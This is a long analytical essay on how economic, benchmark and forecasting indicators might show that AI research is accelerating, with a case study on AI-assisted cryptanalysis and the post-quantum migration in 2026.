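Maresca (2025) had earlier reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's model, each household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it will control, so interest rates rise substantially beforehand. The direction of the effect thus depends on who will own the AI, which investors do not know either.

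Even investors who expect transformative AI might be reluctant to bet on it. They could bet on higher interest rates, but might have to give up the bet if rates fell first. They would also gain nothing if AI killed everyone before other investors changed their minds.

Market moves in the days around AI releases give some idea of how investors react. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

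Investors therefore seem to take AI news seriously, but yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues predict a rise. In a standard model, the fall would mean investors expected slower consumption growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. It could also mean they expected AI to make the rich save more or to improve government finances. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* argues that AI may lower real rates over the next several years, partly because worried people save more. So at least one large bond investor does not treat low rates as a sign that AI will have little effect.

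For these reasons, a change of one or two percentage points in real interest rates is hard to interpret. A rate of 10% would be much stronger evidence, since Chow and colleagues' historical data contained none above 5%.

### Building data centres and using AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) linked an upward revision of this figure to consumer spending and to business investment, which had been increased by the building of AI infrastructure. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. *US-Anleihen*, a German market report, quotes Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson as saying in November that the AI build-out was raising demand and inflation.

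All these effects come from building data centres. They would look much the same if the finished buildings turned out to be useless. To see whether the use of AI is changing the economy, we need other figures:

- **Productivity.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so there is no sign of acceleration.
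- **Unemployment.** HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives a rate of 4.0%. Hiring had stalled, but weak hiring can have many causes.
- **Layoffs.** Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The count also leaves out jobs that they never advertised because AI could do the work.
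- **Labour's share of income.** Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share for 2026 as a whole may be the first below half since records began in 1929.

Labour's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's model predicts. But capital's share was already rising before language models existed, so AI may have contributed little to the change. We also can't compare the 50.4% that doesn't go to labour with his 80% threshold for capital's share, because that 50.4% includes taxes and the earnings of self-employed people.

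The figures show a large effect from building data centres and at most a small one from using AI. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. AI companies employ a tiny share of the workforce, so even a dramatic change in their research would hardly affect national productivity.

### More code, but not much more software

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work may show what will happen later in other occupations. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was probably not much worse. But developers with a target to meet can split their work into smaller changes, and the count does not show how valuable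 each change was.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programming activity with finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the 180% figure, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

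One explanation is Amdahl's law, since people still have to test the software and decide what is worth releasing. Each release might also have improved, but downloads did not rise to match, so users do not seem to have gained much more value. GDP mostly counts what people buy, so it would reflect even less of the increase in coding.

However, an AI company can benefit from software it never releases. If its researchers use new internal software to run more experiments, its models may improve faster. Weak growth in software releases is therefore better evidence against rapid change in the wider economy than against a speed-up in AI research.

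### Investment and chips

Companies have to buy chips before they can use them, so investment should change before output does. Sarma and colleagues regard investment as useful evidence because investors risk their own money on what they expect AI to do. Salkunrakentaja reports that analysts expected large technology companies to invest about $750 billion in 2026. But investment can also rise because investors are too optimistic, or because each company fears falling behind.

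Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Sales growth slowed before METR detected faster progress at Anthropic, so someone who watched only worldwide chip sales would have missed the acceleration. Worldwide sales figures also don't show how many chips a company uses for its own research.

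*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates growth in the capacity to run AI agents over the year to mid-2026, counting all chips sold so far. At that rate, the world's chips could go from running 100,000 copies of an agent to running 460,000 in a year, even if the agent did not improve. The growth came largely from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects it to slow. Capacity therefore helps indicate how quickly AI could take over work once it is good enough, but not whether it is good enough.

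### Which figures would move first?

If AI research speeds up before the rest of the economy, the figures would probably move in roughly this order:

| Figure | When it would probably move | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and chip sales | A year or more before companies use the new capacity | Excessive optimism |
| Capacity to run AI agents | As data centres open | Better chips without better AI |
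| Value of AI companies | When investors change their expectations | A bubble, or a change in interest rates |
| Real interest rates | When bond buyers change their expectations, if at all | Inflation, deficits and borrowing |
| Amount of code written | When AI starts doing much of the programming | Output targets and unimportant code |
| Software releases | Months later, after testing and review | Changes in demand |
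| Productivity outside the technology industry | After firms have reorganised their work | The business cycle |
| Layoffs and unemployment | Around the same time or later | A recession |
| GDP growth from the use of AI | After wide adoption | Data-centre construction |
| Labour's share of income | Over several years | Trends that began before AI |

Researchers disagree about how useful company values would be as an early warning. Kokotajlo thinks they would be a much better guide than GDP, and AI companies' revenue might also show a change sooner. Chow and colleagues object that high share prices cannot reflect a fear of extinction. Even good news about AI might lower share prices, because it could raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits.

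Crunch time would probably begin around the time AI does most of the programming inside AI companies. If so, productivity, employment and GDP would change too late to show that it is beginning, but they could still change before the point of no return if AI spreads gradually.

Official statistics also take time to appear. Bond yields are available daily, but the revised growth figure for July to September 2026 came out only on 25 November. A change that began in October would not appear in quarterly GDP until late January at the earliest, and one unusual quarter would not be enough to tell it from ordinary variation.

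## How can a real change of pace be told from noise?

Every indicator of crunch time also moves for unrelated reasons. A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks the testers chose, and a company's revenue can jump because one product becomes popular. Before treating a change as a warning, we need to know how often similar changes would occur without crunch time and how long a real change takes to stand out from the noise.

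### When is a sign evidence?

A sign is evidence that the window is opening only if it is more likely to appear in that case than otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the window is opening) / P(sign, if it is not)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a window opens in a given year. An indicator gives an alarm in 80% of the years when one opens and in 10% of the years when none does, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Over 1,000 years, it would give 40 true alarms in the 50 years when a window opens and 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, so one alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 30%.

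If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the probability rises to about 77%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%. Most real pairs fall between these cases. For example, if the second indicator is independent half the time and copies the first otherwise, two alarms give a probability of about 41%.

| Probability beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | If a single indicator stays silent |
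|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 5% |

People who start from different probabilities can therefore agree about an alarm and still disagree about whether crunch time has begun. They may also need different degrees of certainty before they act, because a false alarm does much more harm if it leads to a slowdown than if it leads to stockpiling.

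The error rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. We can estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate by checking how often it would have gone off in past years. But there has been no crunch time for transformative AI to test it on, so we have to estimate its hit rate from an argument about what such a period would look like.

### Fast and slow scenarios

At the start of 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote two scenarios for this purpose in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* They describe the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could make a good case for. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

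In the slow scenario, AI keeps improving at tasks with clear answers, but the training methods do not carry over to messier work. AI makes researchers at AI companies only about twice as productive, and by 2035 it has changed the economy about as much as the smartphone did. In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and helps improve its own algorithms, so computing power can substitute for data and human talent. Even in that scenario, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

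| Observation | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Better scores on well-defined maths and coding tests | Expected | Expected |
| Slow adoption because of habit and regulation | Expected | Possible, if it does not hold back AI development |
| Skill at tasks without a clear right answer | Little progress | Large gains |
| Agents that work on long tasks | Mostly disappointing, even after 2030 | Widely useful from 2026 |
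| Resistance to tricks and scams | Remains poor | Improves along with reasoning |
| Major new techniques | One every few years | At least one a year |
| Spending on data centres | May pause | Keeps growing exponentially |

The first two observations fit both scenarios, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. A new record on a maths test is, on its own, weak evidence of which path we are on. Newman thought the most important difference was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that outsiders could see it.

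The evidence on long tasks now favours the fast scenario. Newman's slow scenario assumes that AI progress will be especially difficult beyond problems that take people a few hours. Public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tests, and OpenAI estimates that its agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

AI's weak research judgement is weaker evidence for the slow scenario than it seems, because it is expected for a time in both scenarios. The fast scenario includes an intermediate period in which AI is far better than people at maths and coding but still cannot set a research agenda. Weak judgement would become good evidence for the slow scenario only if it lasted much longer than the fast one allows, and Newman does not say how long that is.

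### Signs that share a cause

Several indicators that seem to confirm one another, such as METR's time horizons and Anthropic's capability index, partly measure the same thing. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the two are closely correlated, probably because both depend heavily on coding by AI agents. A training method that improved only this kind of coding would raise both measures, so a rise in one adds little evidence once we have seen a rise in the other.

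Successive results on one benchmark share the same tasks, and in a March note on sources of error, METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed.

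Different market signals can have the same cause. A popular coding agent brings its maker more revenue and also increases demand for chips, which raises the price of renting them. An observer might count the revenue and the rental price as two separate signs of faster AI progress when both reflect the success of one product.

News coverage also makes one alarm look like several. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*) all wrote about METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Their articles interpret the evidence differently but rest on the same investigation, so reading all three should not make anyone much more confident in its result than reading METR's report alone.

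OpenAI's internal figures are more independent, because they come from the company's own research tasks. The 50% horizon they imply doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, which is faster than METR's old seven-month trend and slower than its latest estimate of 3.6 months. The figures support the view that progress has been rapid, but two measurements cannot show whether the pace changed between them.

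### How CUSUM detects a change

Factories have long faced a similar problem. A machine's output varies a little from hour to hour, and the operator wants to know quickly when the average has shifted. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method now called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the new measurement, and k is a reference value, usually halfway between the old average and the new average that the observer wants to detect. The score rises when a measurement is above k and falls when it is below k, but never drops below zero. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold, h.

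For example, suppose an AI company normally gets 10 useful research results a month and wants to notice a rise to 14. It sets k at 12 and h at 6. In four ordinary months it gets 11, 9, 13 and 10 results, so the score goes 0, 0, 1, 0. The pace then rises, and the next four months bring 14, 15, 13 and 16 results. The score climbs to 2, 5, 6 and 10, passing h and setting off the alarm in the fourth month. None of these months would have been remarkable by itself. But a single freak month with 19 results would also have set off the alarm.

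A higher threshold prevents more false alarms but takes longer to reach. The table shows approximate averages for monthly data with independent, normally distributed noise, when the change equals one standard deviation of that noise. The threshold is also in standard deviations.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4 months |
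| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months |

Each step up in the threshold adds about two months of delay and makes false alarms roughly three times as rare. If the window lasts 12 months, a threshold of 5 leaves very little of it after detection. Small changes are much harder to detect. With one false alarm every ten years, halving the size of the change increases the average delay from about six months to 16.

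CUSUM suits quantities that a company can record every month, such as the number of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. But it assumes that the old average was stable. AI progress has no fixed average speed, so the observer must first decide which past period to treat as normal.

### How long would a change in time horizons take to show?

METR's time horizon is a less convenient measure because results arrive irregularly and each one is uncertain. A rough calculation still gives an idea of the delay.

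Horizons grow exponentially, so their growth is easiest to measure in doublings. A doubling time of seven months means 1/7, or 0.143, doublings a month, and a doubling time of 3.6 months means 0.278. After a switch from the slower pace to the faster one, horizons move ahead of the old trend by about 0.135 doublings a month.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours (5.3, according to Cotra on Planned Obsolescence) to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.95 doublings. An observer who waits until a model is two standard errors above the old trend needs a lead of 1.9 doublings. Luck would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the lead grows by 0.135 doublings a month, reaching 1.9 takes 14 months.

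Fourteen months is longer than Cotra's window of about 12. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to test each model. The delay would matter less if the pace changed well before the window opened, which is likely if AI takes over research gradually.

The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. METR's interval is lopsided because its suite had too few hard tasks to put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. To show that a model is above the old trend, we mainly need a firm lower limit. Using only the lower half of the interval gives a delay of about nine months.

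Harder tests also shorten the delay. On METR's old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, which by the same method implies a delay of about 13 months. On the new suite, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, the interval shrank to 170 to 729 minutes and the implied delay fell to eight months. Lee reports that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is a small price for earlier warning, but few skilled programmers can spare the month such a task would take.

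Combining results from several models also shortens the delay, because independent errors partly cancel out. If a new model appeared every month, each with an independent standard error of 0.95 doublings, the combined results would show the change after about 8 months instead of 14. This estimate assumes that the observer knows the old trend exactly and guesses correctly when the change began.

Errors in different models' time horizons are correlated. If METR overestimates how long its hardest tasks take people, it also overestimates the horizons of strong models but not weak ones, and the trend bends upward even if progress hasn't sped up. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. According to METR, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might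 cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of these figures.

Estimates are also sensitive to single tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A move from 14.5 hours to 20 is almost half a doubling, which would take more than three months at the faster pace. METR later reduced the 14.5-hour estimate to 12 after correcting a mistake in its statistical model.

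### Which trend is the normal one?

Whether a result is above the trend also depends on where the trend starts. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra looked back at three ways she could have extrapolated from a horizon of about five hours in January 2026 to the end of the year:

- The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied about 16 hours.
- The trend since 2024 implied about 43 hours.
- The trend within 2025 implied about 54 hours.

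METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is well above the first extrapolation and well below the other two. An observer could call it an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which extrapolation they use as the baseline.

Pooled data suggest that the pace rose some time ago. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days for models released since 2023 (107 to 161). The intervals do not quite overlap. Todd writes that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend on its own index to early 2024, when many people were saying that AI progress had hit a wall.

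If the doubling time next halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, horizons would gain an extra 0.278 doublings a month. A single estimate as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would show the change in about seven months. If the doubling time fell to one month, the change would show in under three months. Larger accelerations are therefore quicker to detect, provided that the tests still contain tasks that AI cannot do.

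### Todd's three months

Todd asked in spring 2026 whether the previous three months had been the start of an acceleration. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos two months later. Todd's favourite benchmark is revenue, because it is hard to manipulate and companies rarely pay for useless tools.

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. The total grew faster each year because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year throughout, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI kept growing three- to fourfold a year.

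This effect can be strong. In an invented example, one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another grows tenfold, and neither growth rate ever increases.

| Year | Faster company's share at the start | Growth of combined revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 24% | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 48% | 6.6-fold |
| 4 | 72% | 8.2-fold |

Combined revenue does accelerate here, but because the mix of companies is changing, which doesn't show whether AI itself is improving faster. Todd proposed watching what happens once Anthropic earns most of the revenue. If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold, the whole industry will be growing faster than before. If it had mainly been taking customers from OpenAI, its growth should fall towards OpenAI's rate.

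Annual rates also make changes over short periods look more dramatic. Growth of 4.7-fold a year is 47% in three months, and growth of eightfold a year is 68%. After one quarter at the faster rate, revenue would be only 14% higher than at the old rate. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, which is a rate of 81-fold a year. Todd thought growth that fast could not last because there were not enough chips to serve that many customers.

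His other evidence was similarly open to more than one reading:

| Sign of acceleration | Other explanation |
|---|---|
| On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented six months of progress in two | It seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic may have been catching up or have used an unusually large training run |
| Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, compared with twice for Opus 4.6 | The polls were informal, and Greenblatt put the real gain at about 1.6 times, enough to speed up progress only 1.2-fold |
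| The price of renting chips rose by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year | Demand for Anthropic's coding products may have caused a temporary rise |

Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. He thought a fluke or an unusually large model was more likely than a feedback loop, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. This was a reasonable judgement on three months of data, and he was right to look for explanations other than a lasting change.

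METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up starting around October 2025. Its report appeared 13 months after the speed-up began, close to the 14 months in the rough calculation above, although METR had access to internal data. METR also gives AI's help a smaller part in the early speed-up, so its finding does not show that Todd misjudged the cause.

### A jump, a burst or a lasting change

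A single large advance and a lasting rise in pace look the same at first, and only results from later models can distinguish them. For example, an index might normally rise by one point a month. If one unusually large model adds four points and progress then continues as before, the index stays four points above its old trend. If the pace doubles instead, the index is four points above that trend after four months and eight points above it after eight.

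Anthropic's newer, unreleased models were evidence that a jump alone doesn't explain the rise, but it may still explain part of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph contains fewer independent results than it seems to.

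A third possibility is a burst that lasts a few years and then ends. Reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of the computing power for training, so companies could increase that part very quickly without a matching increase in their total budgets.

Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of the computing power and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share rises to 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. In the fourth year it would need more than the total, so from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. If the extra speed came from reinforcement learning's growing share, the doubling time should return to about seven months, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

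Even a temporary speedup would bring crunch time closer. If the doubling time were 3.6 months instead of seven for two years, time horizons would end up about nine times as long as they would otherwise have been. At the slower pace, that extra growth would take almost two more years.

So far there is no clear sign of the slowdown. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which counts somewhat against a burst that was due to end that year but not against one that ends in 2027. Their result doesn't show further acceleration either, since in January METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days, or just under three months, for models released since 2024. The lack of a sign of further acceleration is somewhat at odds with the doubling of speed at Anthropic. The two results can both be right, since time horizons cover public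 models from all companies and METR has changed its tasks, but they do not confirm each other.

The explanations make different predictions about what comes next:

| Explanation | What should happen next | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large model | Progress continues at the old pace from a higher level | Later models of the same size |
| A burst of reinforcement learning | Progress slows when its share of computing power stops rising | Each company's division of computing power between kinds of training |
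| AI speeding up AI research | Progress stays fast or accelerates further | Progress that continues after reinforcement learning has stopped gaining share |

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. He does not find this very reassuring, because if AI contributed less to the speed-up than METR believes, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would also strengthen a feedback loop once AI did the research. His argument is weaker if the easy gains are temporary, because the loop would then depend on harder ones.

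### Predictions made in advance

Anyone who follows enough indicators will eventually find one that looks alarming by chance. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Choosing the baseline after seeing the result also makes false alarms more likely. Registering a prediction in advance removes these choices by fixing the indicator, the threshold and the date.

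Such predictions also yield likelihood ratios. Suppose people who expect fast progress give an event an 80% chance, and people who expect slow progress give it 20%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the fast view, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the fast view 80%. An event that both groups consider equally likely doesn't help decide between their views, however much attention it gets.

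The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts of this kind. Mogensen and Stockton describe its design in *Beyond benchmarks*. The panel consists of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. They predict where AI will be in six months, a year and five years. Topics include benchmark scores, whether companies will report that AI has slowed their hiring, and whether AI will be able to plan an event in the real world. Cotra likes the panel because its members explain the views behind their forecasts, so others can later see which views did best.

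The range of questions is probably LEAP's greatest strength. Newman's scenarios predict similar test scores but different results on messy work, such as planning an event. The panel's forecasts could also help detect surprises. If they were well calibrated, each result would have a one in ten chance of exceeding the panel's 90th percentile, and the chance of three or more of five unrelated results doing so would be less than 1%. If that happened, progress would almost certainly be faster than the panel had understood, even if no single result was decisive.

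But this only works if the five results are unrelated, and one new model could affect all of them. The forecasters also read the same reports, so they may make the same mistakes, and averaging over 200 people does not correct those. Cotra came third in a contest to predict AI progress during 2025, but decided within weeks that her forecasts for 2026 were too low.

In a 12-month window, a six-month LEAP question could be settled in time to help, but the panel's first five-year questions will not be settled before about 2030. The short questions are therefore more useful for detection, although nobody yet knows how reliably they would reveal the start of crunch time. More regular data would make them easier to write and score. AI companies usually publish test results when they release a model, so they choose the timing. Mogensen and Stockton report Cotra's proposal that each company instead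 publish its highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

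## Can crunch time begin in one domain first?

In 2026, AI changed a few fields much faster than it changed the economy as a whole. Crunch time can begin in one of these fields by itself, but a sudden change of pace is not enough to show that it has. Two conditions should hold:

- AI's ability in the domain is growing faster than the domain's institutions can adapt.
- People are making choices now that will be costly to reverse.

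Chess shows why both matter. Computers overtook the best players in the late 1990s, much faster than anyone could rethink the game, but no decision was urgent because chess federations could change their rules at any time. Cryptography is different, and cryptographers already had a rule for deciding when it is too late to act.

### Mosca's inequality

Secure internet connections usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In RSA, for example, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. A large quantum computer could solve this problem, so governments are switching to "post-quantum" methods that should resist quantum attacks.

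The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether a switch like this will finish in time. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years needed to change the systems, and z the years until someone can break the current code. It is already late if

x + y > z

How long a message must stay secret matters because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

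The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, dated 22 June 2026, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods of agreeing on keys. A realistic value for y is therefore 4.5 years. If an agency's messages must stay secret for 10 years (x) and someone will break the current encryption in 12 (z), then x + y is 14.5, which exceeds z by 2.5 years.

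This excess is how long the agency sends messages it can't protect for long enough. A message sent two years after the order stays secret for exactly the 10 years it needs, but messages sent between then and the end of the switch, at 4.5 years, become readable too soon. If the code fails after only six years, so do messages sent up to four years before the order, and switching can't protect the copies that spies already have.

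The rule also shows how long the old code must hold out:

| Switch complete | Secrets that last 1 year | Secrets that last 10 years | Secrets that last 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 (a very fast switch) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2052 |
| End of 2030 (most important US federal systems) | End of 2031 | End of 2040 | End of 2055 |
| End of 2035 (remaining US federal systems, large British organisations) | End of 2036 | End of 2045 | End of 2060 |

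The 2035 dates come from MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

For digital signatures, x is usually close to zero, since nobody can forge a signature until the code is broken. This may be why the order allows an extra year for them. Hardware is an exception because many devices contain a chip that checks the signature on each software update. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that such components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If an agency buys such a device and plans to keep it for 15 years, y is 15 years unless the agency pays to replace it early.

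AI matters mainly because it could shorten z. The June order gave quantum computers as its reason and did not mention AI. But a mathematical discovery might let ordinary computers break a code, and z ends when either that discovery or a capable quantum computer arrives. If each had an independent 20% chance of happening by 2035, the chance that the code fails by then would be 36%, so someone who watched only quantum hardware would underestimate the danger.

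### Cryptography from July to December 2026

The first major event concerned HAWK, a proposed US standard for post-quantum signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that halved HAWK's effective key size. Experts had missed it during two years of review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

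The estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but removed much of its efficiency advantage. Its designers, who had known of the result since June, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after Anthropic made the result public, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026).

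In September, AI helped break two factoring records. Researchers use a set of public challenge numbers to measure how large an RSA key anyone can break. The record had been 829 bits since 2020, when a team used the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core (*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020)). On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of AI coding agents. The work took about two weeks and $414,000 of computing, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to reach 896 bits.

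Lu's agents made a known method run faster on modern chips but did not find a new one. The work of factoring grows steeply with the size of the number, so 2,048-bit RSA keys, a common size, stayed out of reach, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a quantum attack that would beat existing methods only on keys far larger than those in use. Anthropic called it "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in the kind of lattice these standards use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in a less efficient kind of lattice. A new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, advised everyone to continue switching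 to post-quantum systems, because the old ones are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

Two days later, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their switch immediately. It described the AI companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but will take time to reach most users.

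On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new US standards. The companies did not publish their methods or say when they made the discoveries, but they brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

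### How much warning did these events give?

| Earlier event | Time before the NSA's call | What it showed | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK result, 28 July | 18 weeks | AI could find a weakness that experts had missed | Proposed standards often fail during review |
| Factoring records, 3 and 19 September | 13 and 11 weeks | AI could make a known attack much cheaper | The method was old, and common key sizes stayed safe |
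| Rumours, from 24 November | 8 days | Experts suspected an unpublished discovery | The rumours went beyond anything the companies later disclosed |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | 2 days | AI could advance the theory behind the new standards | The attack was impractical |

The HAWK result was the best sign because, surprisingly, an AI system found the weakness in days with a non-specialist guiding it. Anthropic noted that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. HAWK's failure alone was unremarkable, since another candidate, SIKE, had earlier been broken in an hour on a laptop.

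At least one expert, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, understood the implications by the day after the announcement. He wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used familiar tools more thoroughly than people had. He thought too few people had studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, including RSA, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remained, so AI could make real progress there. He was less worried about the ciphers that encrypt data once two computers share a key, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to analyse.

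Green's post gave readers four months' notice of the kind of discovery that the companies announced in December. The factoring records were less informative, because better engineering can break a record without any new mathematics. The rumours were a mixed sign. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 24 November that he was nearly certain the AI companies were keeping important discoveries to themselves, and he was right. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) describes how this claim turned into a widespread belief that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, which neither company has reported doing.

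Four months is less than a tenth of the 4.5 years that the White House allowed. The true warning time may be longer, because it ends only when a hostile group can exploit such a weakness, and nobody knows when that will be. The warning was also more useful than these figures suggest, because the switch to post-quantum methods had already begun. Green thought AI could hardly have become good at finding such flaws at a better time. By December, post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

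How long a switch takes also depends on how much an organisation will spend. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need about half a year, though they have more money, more engineers and newer equipment than most government agencies.

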